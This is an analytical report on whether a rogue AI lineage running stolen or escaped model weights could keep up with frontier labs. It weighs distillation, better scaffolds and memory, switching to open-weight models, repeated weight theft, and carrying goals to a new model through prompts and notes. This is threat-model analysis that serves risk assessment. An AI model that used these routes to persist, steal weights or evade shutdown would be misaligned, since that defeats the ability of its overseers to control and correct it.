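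The student also can't learn from a model until it has access to that model, and then it needs time to gather examples and train. Even so, distillation could keep a lineage a roughly constant distance behind whichever teacher it could reach, instead of falling another month behind every month. This would last as long as the lineage could afford the examples and had enough hardware for a student of adequate size. If frontier models grew and its own hardware didn't, each new student would capture less of its teacher's ability.

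### The accusations of 2026

Companies that sell access to their models say competitors are already distilling them on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaching its terms by training their own models on Claude's outputs. It counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 13 million by MiniMax.

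According to Anthropic, all three wanted Claude's most distinctive skills, such as programming, using tools and reasoning as an agent. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which could supply rewards for RL on tasks that no program can check. MiniMax was still collecting Claude's outputs when Anthropic released a new model, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic's account is accurate, a well-organised follower can start learning from a new model almost as soon as it is released.

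Epoch AI assumes that each exchange was about 10,000 tokens long. MiniMax would then have obtained at least 100 billion tokens, more than 20 times the size of the dataset used to train the models distilled from R1. DeepSeek would have obtained about 1.5 billion, a third the size of that dataset. This could have improved particular skills, but it seems unlikely to explain most of DeepSeek's progress.

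OpenAI made a similar complaint in a letter to the US Congress on 12 February. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI claimed that Chinese developers have moved on from collecting written reasoning to longer procedures that combine generated examples, large-scale data cleaning and a form of reinforcement. These procedures are much more elaborate than fine-tuning on posted ChatGPT conversations.

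By September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) had named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the first three companies, and had described distillation as the "core" of their strategy. China rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

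The accusers have an interest in making these accusations. Anthropic competes with these developers and uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China. American developers have also trained on other people's work. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately include machine-written text, though some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. This statement covers only the base model, so it doesn't rule out distillation in later stages.

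Some researchers accept that distillation happens but think its importance is exaggerated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls text from frontier models a fantastic way to give a model its first reasoning skills, but says other training has to take over after that. On this view, Chinese developers would not slow down much without distillation. Ho similarly expects followers to need large-scale RL of their own, because a model has to learn from its own mistakes across many kinds of tasks.

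These disputes concern companies with researchers and thousands of chips, which can combine distillation with their other work. A rogue lineage would have fewer resources of its own and would depend more on the models it learns from. It would also have to send a very large number of questions to companies that look for this kind of traffic.

### If the incumbents close the door

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, published the brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) on the same day as Anthropic's accusations. The brief separates distillation that a model's owner permits from "adversarial" distillation, in which the student's developer often sees only the teacher's outputs. How good the student becomes depends partly on how many outputs its developer can get and how much computing power is available for training. The brief also warns that the student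 may acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

Anthropic has since claimed, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. This is early evidence from the company itself. A 90 per cent cut to MiniMax's 100 billion tokens would leave 10 billion, more than twice what R1's students needed. A 99 per cent cut would leave one billion, too little to repeat DeepSeek's experiment but far more than the 1,000 examples used for s1. Such defences should therefore hinder broad copying more than copying one narrow skill.

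Hiding the teacher's reasoning deprives the student of the most valuable part of the data. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies typically conceal the full reasoning of their models, and distillers particularly want it. DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, nearly all of which were reasoning. A student that saw only the final answers would learn very little about how to reach them. It could still use those answers to mark its own attempts in RL, but that costs much more and may work less well. In DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion weights, the student trained by RL alone scored 26 points lower on AIME than the one that had seen the teacher's reasoning.

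The incumbents could also keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers. If the strongest available teacher were six months behind the best private model, even a perfect student would be at least that far behind. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects such restrictions to cause only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. A lineage would be in a worse position than either.

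It could learn from open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. Lambert suggests in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best of these are now strong enough that Claude or GPT isn't needed, and that they may be easier to distil from. Their owners can't hide the output probabilities or the reasoning from someone who runs the weights. But open-weight models trail the frontier by months, and a model distilled from one would usually be weaker still. A lineage with enough hardware to run an open-weight model would often do better to use it directly, and distil it only to get a smaller model that more of its machines could run.

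## Can better software, memory and longer thinking replace training?

A lineage could also get better results without changing its weights. It could run the model in better software, keep notes on what worked, or let the model think longer and make more attempts. Unlike fine-tuning, these methods don't require a training run, and much of the software is free.

### What a scaffold adds

A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, also called a harness, to operate a computer. The scaffold sends the model the task, runs the command the model writes, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. A simple scaffold offers little more than a command line. Elaborate ones add tools for editing files, a to-do list, checks before the agent submits its work, and helper agents that do part of the work.

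In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added such parts one at a time to a plain scaffold. They used ProgramBench, where an agent has to write from scratch a program that behaves like an existing one. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 per cent with the plain scaffold. File tools added 4.6 points, and helpers with narrow jobs, such as comparing the new program with the original, added 5.9. A to-do list added little. Helpers with general roles such as "code generation" lowered the score. Compressing the history lowered it by 4.9 points, probably because this removed requirements that the agent needed later. All the parts together brought the score to 50.3 per cent.

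Much of the gain came from directing the agent's work better. On one task, the agent in the plain scaffold ran the original program 133 times to see what it did and passed 25 per cent of the tests. In the full scaffold, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68 per cent. On another task, the agent stopped after three runs in the plain scaffold but made 45 in the full one, and the share of tests it passed rose from 62 to 75 per cent.

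Estimates of how much scaffolds matter vary widely. Many come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which GPT-5 solved 46 per cent of a small version of this benchmark in one scaffold and 12 per cent in another. But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three mature scaffolds and found that most differences they could measure precisely were under 5 points. On the hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered about 13 per cent of the results, about the same share as rerunning the same scaffold.

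Both findings can be true if a bad scaffold greatly lowers scores but good ones perform about equally well. Liu and Han mention one scaffold whose score rose from 19 to 73 per cent once it had a full connection to the test. If so, a lineage could get most of the benefit by downloading any competent scaffold.

### Learning from the prompt

A model may use an unfamiliar tool correctly after reading its manual. This is in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the manual stays in the prompt. The next session starts from the same weights, so the scaffold has to save the text and supply it again, and the model has to process it every time. Fine-tuning takes more compute at first, but it stores what the model learned in the weights, so later sessions don't need the manual.

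The prompt also has a maximum length, called the context window. When a long task exceeds it, the scaffold must drop or summarise part of the history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much can depend on that choice. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and it scores agents on how few actions they need compared with people. The official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest history once the total passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Summaries may work better on ARC-AGI-3 than on ProgramBench because the rules of a small game fit into a few lines.

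GPT-6 Astra gained even more from a change of scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on unpublished games. In the standard scaffold, where the model carries forward only notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000. In a scaffold that preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9 per cent for about $19,000. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent in that scaffold, compared with 35.2 per cent in the standard one. News reports often compare the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the standard scaffold, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

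The new software kept what the model had already worked out instead of discarding it. Neither change taught a model anything about the games. A lineage that runs its own weights can keep all of the model's reasoning, so it could get this improvement for free, but only once.

In-context learning is also limited by what the model can understand and apply. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests "skills", written procedures that an agent can consult. Procedures written by human experts raised agents' average pass rate from 24.3 to 40.6 per cent, according to *SoK* (2026). Procedures that the agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. *SkillsBench* attributes the drop to procedures that the agents never opened, effort that went into writing instead of working, and confident mistakes. Because these models could follow advice that they couldn't have produced, a lineage would gain more from collecting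 other people's instructions than from writing its own, although *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit shrinks when an agent has to find the right ones in a collection of 34,000.

### Trying again until something works

A model that usually fails can still succeed if it tries often enough and something can tell which attempt worked. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, and a checker never makes a mistake, then k attempts succeed with probability

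P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With k = 20, this gives 88 per cent when p = 0.1 and 18 per cent when p = 0.01. When p = 0, it gives zero for any k.

An average success rate can be misleading here. Suppose a model averages 10 per cent because it has a 20 per cent chance per attempt on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Twenty attempts at each task would then solve 49 per cent of the tasks, rather than the 88 per cent expected if every task had a 10 per cent chance, and more attempts would never solve more than half.

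The checker matters just as much. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being right (p = 0.1), the first answer the checker accepts is right only about 53 per cent of the time, and more attempts don't help. Software tests and formal proofs make fairly good checkers, but open-ended work has nothing comparable. Without a checker, the agent can take its most common answer, but that fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

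*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. The system collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models get the puzzle as text in some attempts and as a picture in others, and in some they write a program to solve it. Three further calls to GPT-5.2 compare the working behind all the answers and choose the two guesses.

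The system solved 72.9 per cent of the non-public puzzles at $38.99 each. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 52.9 per cent at $1.90 each. The system thus scored 20 percentage points higher but cost about 20 times as much per puzzle, though Land thinks failed calls to the model's servers roughly doubled the system's cost.

Land's records for the public puzzles show where the method fails. The system got 128 of 167 test grids right, or 77 per cent. It had at least one correct candidate for 144, or 86 per cent, so a perfect checker would have raised the score by about nine points. On 22 grids, the system failed and none of its candidates was right. The judges beat a majority vote by seven grids. On one of them, 20 candidates gave one of two wrong answers, and the judges picked the only correct one.

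### Agents that edit their own scaffolds

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let agents improve their own scaffolds while the model's weights stayed frozen. The system began with one coding agent that had two tools. In each round, it picked an agent from an archive, and that agent read the logs of its failures, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code. Weaker versions stayed available because some led to better ones later.

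After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and begun to try a task several times and select the best attempt. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes successors, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while it works.

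The SWE-bench result needs some discounting because SWE-bench scores are a poor guide to unfamiliar work. Zhang and colleagues themselves thought the benchmark was probably in the models' training data. Liu and Han later found that when they gave DeepSeek and Qwen models web access, the models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71 per cent of trials. This is not evidence that the self-editing agents cheated, and remembered fixes would also have helped the agent they started from.

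The starting scaffold was also very weak. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 19 per cent of the tasks, while the version produced by two weeks of self-editing solved 59.5 per cent. According to Hu and colleagues' figures, the same model solves 52.8 per cent with mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold that people wrote and that is free to download. The two tests did not use quite the same tasks, but self-editing seems to have gained only about 7 points over mini-SWE-agent, compared with about 40 over the starting scaffold. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits how much their system can improve.

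### How far the lessons carry

The scaffold that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, nearly as much as the one that evolved on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot scaffold raised the SWE-bench score only from 20 to 24.5 per cent. By contrast, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) released a scaffold that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves, which would not help at all with a new game.

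Stored experience can help an AI with new tasks under similar conditions. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a memory built from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points. It made no clear difference on airline customer-service tasks, where few failures of the relevant kind remained. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that memories from one kind of programming help with another mainly by passing on working habits, such as making small changes and testing them. Specific algorithms accounted for 5.5 per cent of the gains. In *Memory Tax* (2026), several more elaborate memory methods did worse on tool-use tasks than simply looking up similar past attempts.

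A lineage could spread useful notes among all its copies, and Anthropic has tested notes passed between copies, but notes go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents tasks that depended on something from an earlier task. They succeeded 3 to 10 per cent of the time without that experience, and 97 to 100 per cent of the time with valid experience in the conversation. When the experience was out of date, they succeeded 46 per cent of the time after one earlier task, 33 per cent after three and 26 per cent after ten. A large stock of old notes could therefore mislead a copy more than a small one, so somebody or something would have to keep the notes current.

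### An old model in better software

A few published results allow a direct comparison between an older model in a good scaffold and a newer one in a plainer scaffold. The first row of the table comes from Hu and colleagues, the second from the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), and the last from OpenAI and ARC Prize.

| Test | Older model | Score (%) | Newer model | Score (%) |
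|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands | 66.4 | Claude 4 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent | 64.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4 in SWE-agent with tools | 73.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent | 76.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, keeping its reasoning (public games) | 38.3 | GPT-6 Astra in the standard scaffold (non-public games) | 62.7 |

The two Sonnet models are three months apart, and the two Opus models are six months apart. Liu and Han cite research in which repeated runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points, so both SWE-bench comparisons are close to ties. On this evidence, a good scaffold can make up for a three-month gap in progress, and perhaps a six-month one. But a good scaffold did not bring GPT-5.6 Sol near Astra, even though the public games appear to be easier.

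Scaffolds cannot make up for larger differences between models. Liu and Han ran their seven models on the 45 hardest SWE-bench tasks they could use. Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 36 in every scaffold, while none of the other six models solved more than 27 in any. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that the best scaffold differs between models and tasks, so choosing well may still help a little.

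### Who pays for the extra thinking

All these methods use inference compute, which a small lineage also lacks. In Hu and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, Qwen3.7-Max in the plain scaffold read about 85 tokens for each one it wrote, because the scaffold resent the growing history at every step. Storing intermediate results reduces the compute needed for this repeated reading but takes up memory.

An agent that retries until a checker accepts its answer needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. An old model with p = 0.1 therefore averages ten attempts for each task it completes, while a newer one with p = 0.5 averages two. If an attempt costs the same for both, the old model's work costs five times as much. This is a serious handicap for a lineage that sells its work, but less serious for one that needs a single success.

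Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this kind of expense will be a heavy burden on the whole field. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he points out that METR's chart of the ever longer tasks AI can complete leaves out what the work costs. In Epoch AI's summary of his broader argument, reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models use longer outputs, which users must pay for on every task. Ord compared the returns to inference and reinforcement learning using a chart that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the model's score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from 33 to 66. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match a hundredfold increase in inference.

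Epoch AI agrees that the expense is real but doubts it will last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI also says that Ord's data on reinforcement learning is limited, and concedes that benchmarks may overstate how capable small, cheap models are.

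Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also disputes Ord's premise. It found that the cost of AI agents, as a share of what people would cost for the same tasks, had not risen from one frontier model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every three months.

Ord's burden would shrink for a lineage that could move to newer, smaller models. The saving in Epoch AI's example came from replacing o4-mini with GPT-5.2. A lineage that kept its stolen model would benefit only from cheaper chips and faster software for running it, and chip rents rose in 2026, so its burden would last.

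### The incumbents have the same software

A scaffold that improves an old model may also improve a new one, so a rogue lineage can catch up this way only if weaker models gain more from scaffolds than stronger ones do.

On routine bug fixing, the gains from better software often shrink as models improve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 13.6 points higher on SWE-bench with OpenHands than with mini-SWE-agent, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 5.5 points higher. Land likewise expects the advantage of systems like his over their best single model to narrow as models improve. Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves 95 per cent of a test can gain at most five points. But incumbents can give their models harder work than the test, where there is still room to improve.

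A ceiling can't explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about the same on the harder SWE-bench Pro in a simple scaffold (33.7 per cent) as in an elaborate one (34.3 per cent), because most of the test was still unsolved. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models on this kind of task, so the models need less guidance. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models and found that those with higher scores varied less between scaffolds on one measure of success, but not when only full marks counted.

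On open-ended work, better scaffolds can instead help stronger models more. On ProgramBench, only the newest Qwen and DeepSeek models consistently did better in the elaborate scaffold, apparently because weaker ones couldn't manage its extra options. Similarly, on ARC-AGI-3, better memory removed 29 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall from a perfect score and 96 per cent of Astra's at the same reasoning setting, although the two models played different games. Good scaffolds may therefore help a lineage keep up on routine repairs while helping the incumbents pull further ahead on building whole programs and exploring unfamiliar problems.

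## Could it keep up by switching to newer models?

A lineage can also replace its weights with a better model that it downloads, without any training. It keeps the same machines, scaffold and notes. Its capability lag then stops growing by a month every month and follows the lag of open-weight models, provided that its hardware can run the best of them.

### How to measure a borrowed lag

Most estimates of the open-weight lag take the best open-weight model on a given day and find when the closed frontier first passed its score. On 19 April 2026, that model was GLM-5.1, according to the scores in Epoch AI's May table. It scored just below GPT-5, so the lag was 255 days, the time since GPT-5's release. The next day, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag fell to 153 days. A lineage that always ran the best open-weight model would have gone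 from more than eight months behind to five months behind overnight, and then started falling further behind again.

Open-weight developers took eight and a half months to match GPT-5. That count runs forward from a closed model, so it shows how long a stolen copy stays ahead of open-weight models. For a lineage that downloads its models, the relevant count runs backward from the best open-weight model to the closed model it matches. Researchers can complete the backward count today, whereas nobody knows yet how long the newest closed models will stay ahead.

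Epoch AI repeated the backward count for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. Its rule is lenient, because it treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of many resamples of the benchmark results. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score would raise the average to six months. Six months fits the 8-point gap better, since a frontier that gains 14 points a year takes about seven months to gain 8. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points.

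*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. When the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December, no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka gives release-day lags of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Release-day figures understate how far behind a rogue lineage falls, because it has to keep using each model until the next one arrives.

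### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers used different tests and mostly found longer lags. Dborin (2026) averaged 18 benchmarks in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Several groups tested only cyber skills, such as finding flaws in software. They include the UK AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry, who used a cyber version of the ECI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

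| Source | Tests | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| Dborin | 18 general benchmarks | Up to June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | 291 cyber tasks | 2026 | 5.7 months |
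| AISI | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The length of the task explains some of the spread. On 70 short cyber tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked cyber skill or because it struggles with long tasks in general. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

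The lag depends even more on whether developers can see the test questions. Across 17 benchmarks, it was roughly 4 to 6 months in 2026 where the questions were public and 8 to 10 months where they were private. Besides tuning their models to the public tests, open-weight developers may have let some of the questions into their training data. But the 8 to 10 month figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions occasionally work a little worse than the original. Some closed developers may also have seen questions that were supposed to be private.

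Ordinary work may resemble the private tests more than the public ones. In the SemiAnalysis study *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, which they attribute partly to Anthropic's better software around the model. A lineage would have to handle many situations that no benchmark covers, so its lag would probably be nearer eight months than four.

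All of these figures compare models that the public can use. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable. An incumbent that used an unreleased model internally for four months would be four months further ahead of the lineage than the table shows. Open-weight developers also hold models back, but the lineage can't use those models until they are released.

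### Is the lag shrinking?

Open-weight models' lag on one general index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin fitted a line to that lag and, half joking, extended it until it reached zero on 3 December 2026. He warned that one index doesn't give the whole picture, and his average across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat. In a comparison Raschka published on the predicted date, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

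The other trends conflict. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so on cyber tasks the lag has narrowed. On the 17 benchmarks, both the public and private lags were smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since.

Cloutier and colleagues think the lag grows and shrinks in cycles. A leading company finds a new way to train models and jumps ahead, the others work out what it did, and the lag closes until the next discovery. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each. In the first era, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open-weight models did not close that gap until July 2024. In the second, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the third,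 which began with models that work as agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with each era.

Three eras are too few to establish a halving, and the last figure depends on which model the count starts from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to pass it, which is more than half of 8.5 months. The figures also measure only how long open-weight models took to catch up with the first model of each era. While open-weight developers were catching up with Opus 4.5, Anthropic was building its successors. The cycle is more plausible than the halving. If it continues, a lineage that downloads its models will fall furthest behind just after somebody invents a new kind of training, and will recover some months later.

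### What the hardware allows

The best downloadable models are too big for scattered home computers. Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model has 2.4 trillion weights, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. At one byte per weight, the weights alone would fill the memory of thirty H100s. Renting those chips at the index price used earlier would cost about $740,000 a year. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality. One installation can handle many tasks at once.

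A lineage would have the same trouble with stolen weights. *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* guesses that Claude Mythos needs twenty or thirty of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to run. It argues that current models are too large to survive "in the wild" because somebody would notice an intruder using that much expensive hardware.

Switching can even make a lineage cheaper to run. At advertised prices, AISI's longest test runs cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those prices include any company profit, so the models may differ less in how much computation they use. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also weaker on these long runs.

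For models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500, Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, using data up to August 2025. It warned that the true lag may be longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. Epoch's May 2026 table suggests a lag of roughly ten months. The hosted version of a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion weights scored just under 145 in February 2026, ten months after OpenAI's o3 had passed that score. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a model of this size takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits in the card's 32 gigabytes of memory.

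The difference in ability may be larger than ten months suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 20 for the best small downloadable models. So a lineage spread over single machines could download the same files as one with a few racks of chips, but it would run much weaker models.

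### If the downloads stop

Well-funded companies train the open-weight models, so the lag between those models and the frontier indicates how well a lineage could keep up by downloading models, not by training its own. @IT, reporting an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, notes that the Chinese state supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a fund of about $8 billion. A lineage that relied on downloads would therefore depend on decisions that other people make for their own reasons.

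Some of those people have already become less generous. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model. It published those of Llama 3.1 96 days after the announcement, never released those of its planned Behemoth model, and then kept Muse Spark closed. Alibaba put the 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.8 under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-weight version, and Tom's Hardware reports that customers can reach its larger Qwen 4 model only through Alibaba's service. Moonshot also tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and K3.

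Withholding weights would hinder a rogue lineage far more than a stricter licence, which it could ignore. If other developers followed Alibaba and released the weights of only their smaller models, a lineage with plenty of chips would lose most of its advantage over one with a single graphics card, and its lag behind the frontier might grow from several months to nearly a year.

If every developer stopped releasing open-weight models, the lineage would be stuck with the last good one it could download. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026. Without a better release, it would be 15 months behind a year later, falling behind as fast as stolen weights that nobody updates. The lineage would lose less ground if only some developers stopped. On Raschka's index, the best American open-weight model in December was Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind, so without the Chinese models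 the lag would have been about six months instead of three.

Companies seem unlikely to stop releasing open models entirely any time soon. RedMonk says Nvidia releases models to sell more chips, while Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract cloud customers. But RedMonk thinks start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have produced some of the strongest open models, have a harder time making these releases profitable. In July 2026, the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies signed a letter against restricting open models.

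Open-weight developers could also keep releasing models but fall further behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models, now three to six months behind, could fall as much as nine months behind, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and the incumbents have tightened their defences against distillation. It cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases for lack of chips. The nine-month figure is a journalist's estimate, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was much less than nine months behind on Raschka's index. Still, anything that slows these developers would equally slow a lineage that depends on them.

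### Stealing again

A lineage could also steal newer models from the incumbents. If it steals the best model in the world every T months and leaves it unchanged between thefts, its lag grows from zero to T months by the next theft, so the average lag is T/2. With a theft every year, it would be six months behind on average. If each stolen model had already been out for two months, the average lag would be two months longer. A lineage that stole an unreleased model would briefly be ahead of anything the public could use.

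If thefts are irregular, the average lag is longer than T/2, where T is the average wait between thefts. Suppose the waits alternate between one month and eleven. The average wait is still six months, but the lineage spends most of its time in the long waits, so its average lag is about five months instead of three. If thefts happen completely at random, the average lag is T.

The option of downloading limits what theft can add. If open-weight models always trail by L months, the lineage runs its stolen model for L months after each theft and then switches to the best download. For regular thefts more than L months apart, its average lag is

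L − L² / (2T)

If open models lag the frontier by 4 months and the lineage successfully steals a frontier model every 12 months, its average lag is 3.3 months, only about three weeks less than with downloading alone. If open models lag by 9 months, in line with the private benchmarks, yearly theft would reduce the average to 5.6 months. Yearly theft would help far more if there were no open releases, because it would hold the average lag at six months while an unchanged copy fell further behind.

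Repeating a theft is harder than the formula implies. The company will probably have improved its security after the last one and may have better models helping to guard the new weights. The lineage would be attacking with its old model when it most needs a new one. It wouldn't face this problem if a person leaked the weights, but it can't count on a leak every year.

### What survives a change of weights

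If a lineage replaces its stolen GPT-5 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the old lineage ends and a new one begins on the same machines. This follows from the definition at the start, which limits a lineage to copies and their modified descendants, because Kimi is not descended from GPT-5. Someone trying to shut the operation down might see no difference, since the same accounts, software and notes would still be in use, perhaps for the same purpose. Whether the purpose carries over depends on whether it was stored in GPT-5's weights or in the notes and software.

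The easiest way for a rogue AI to carry its goals over to a new model is to put them in the prompt. A scaffold can give every new model the same statement of goals and the same notes, as with agents that consist of a few text files. Current open-weight models would probably follow most such instructions. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of these models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but usually did it after a few more attempts.

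However, an agent follows a written goal less reliably than one it was trained towards. A goal could get lost when the scaffold compresses the agent's history, as some requirements probably did on ProgramBench. Copies that rewrite their own notes can change the goal slightly each time. The new model also has its own habits. *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* notes that frontier models seem to have a personality that persists when the instructions change. It describes a scenario in which an escaped model's weights circulate widely and many companies run them for customers. Those copies would think alike but have no memory of the escape and perhaps no common goal, so they would be a lineage only in the sense that they share weights. An agent that moves from GPT-5 to Kimi with its notes would instead continue everything except the weights.

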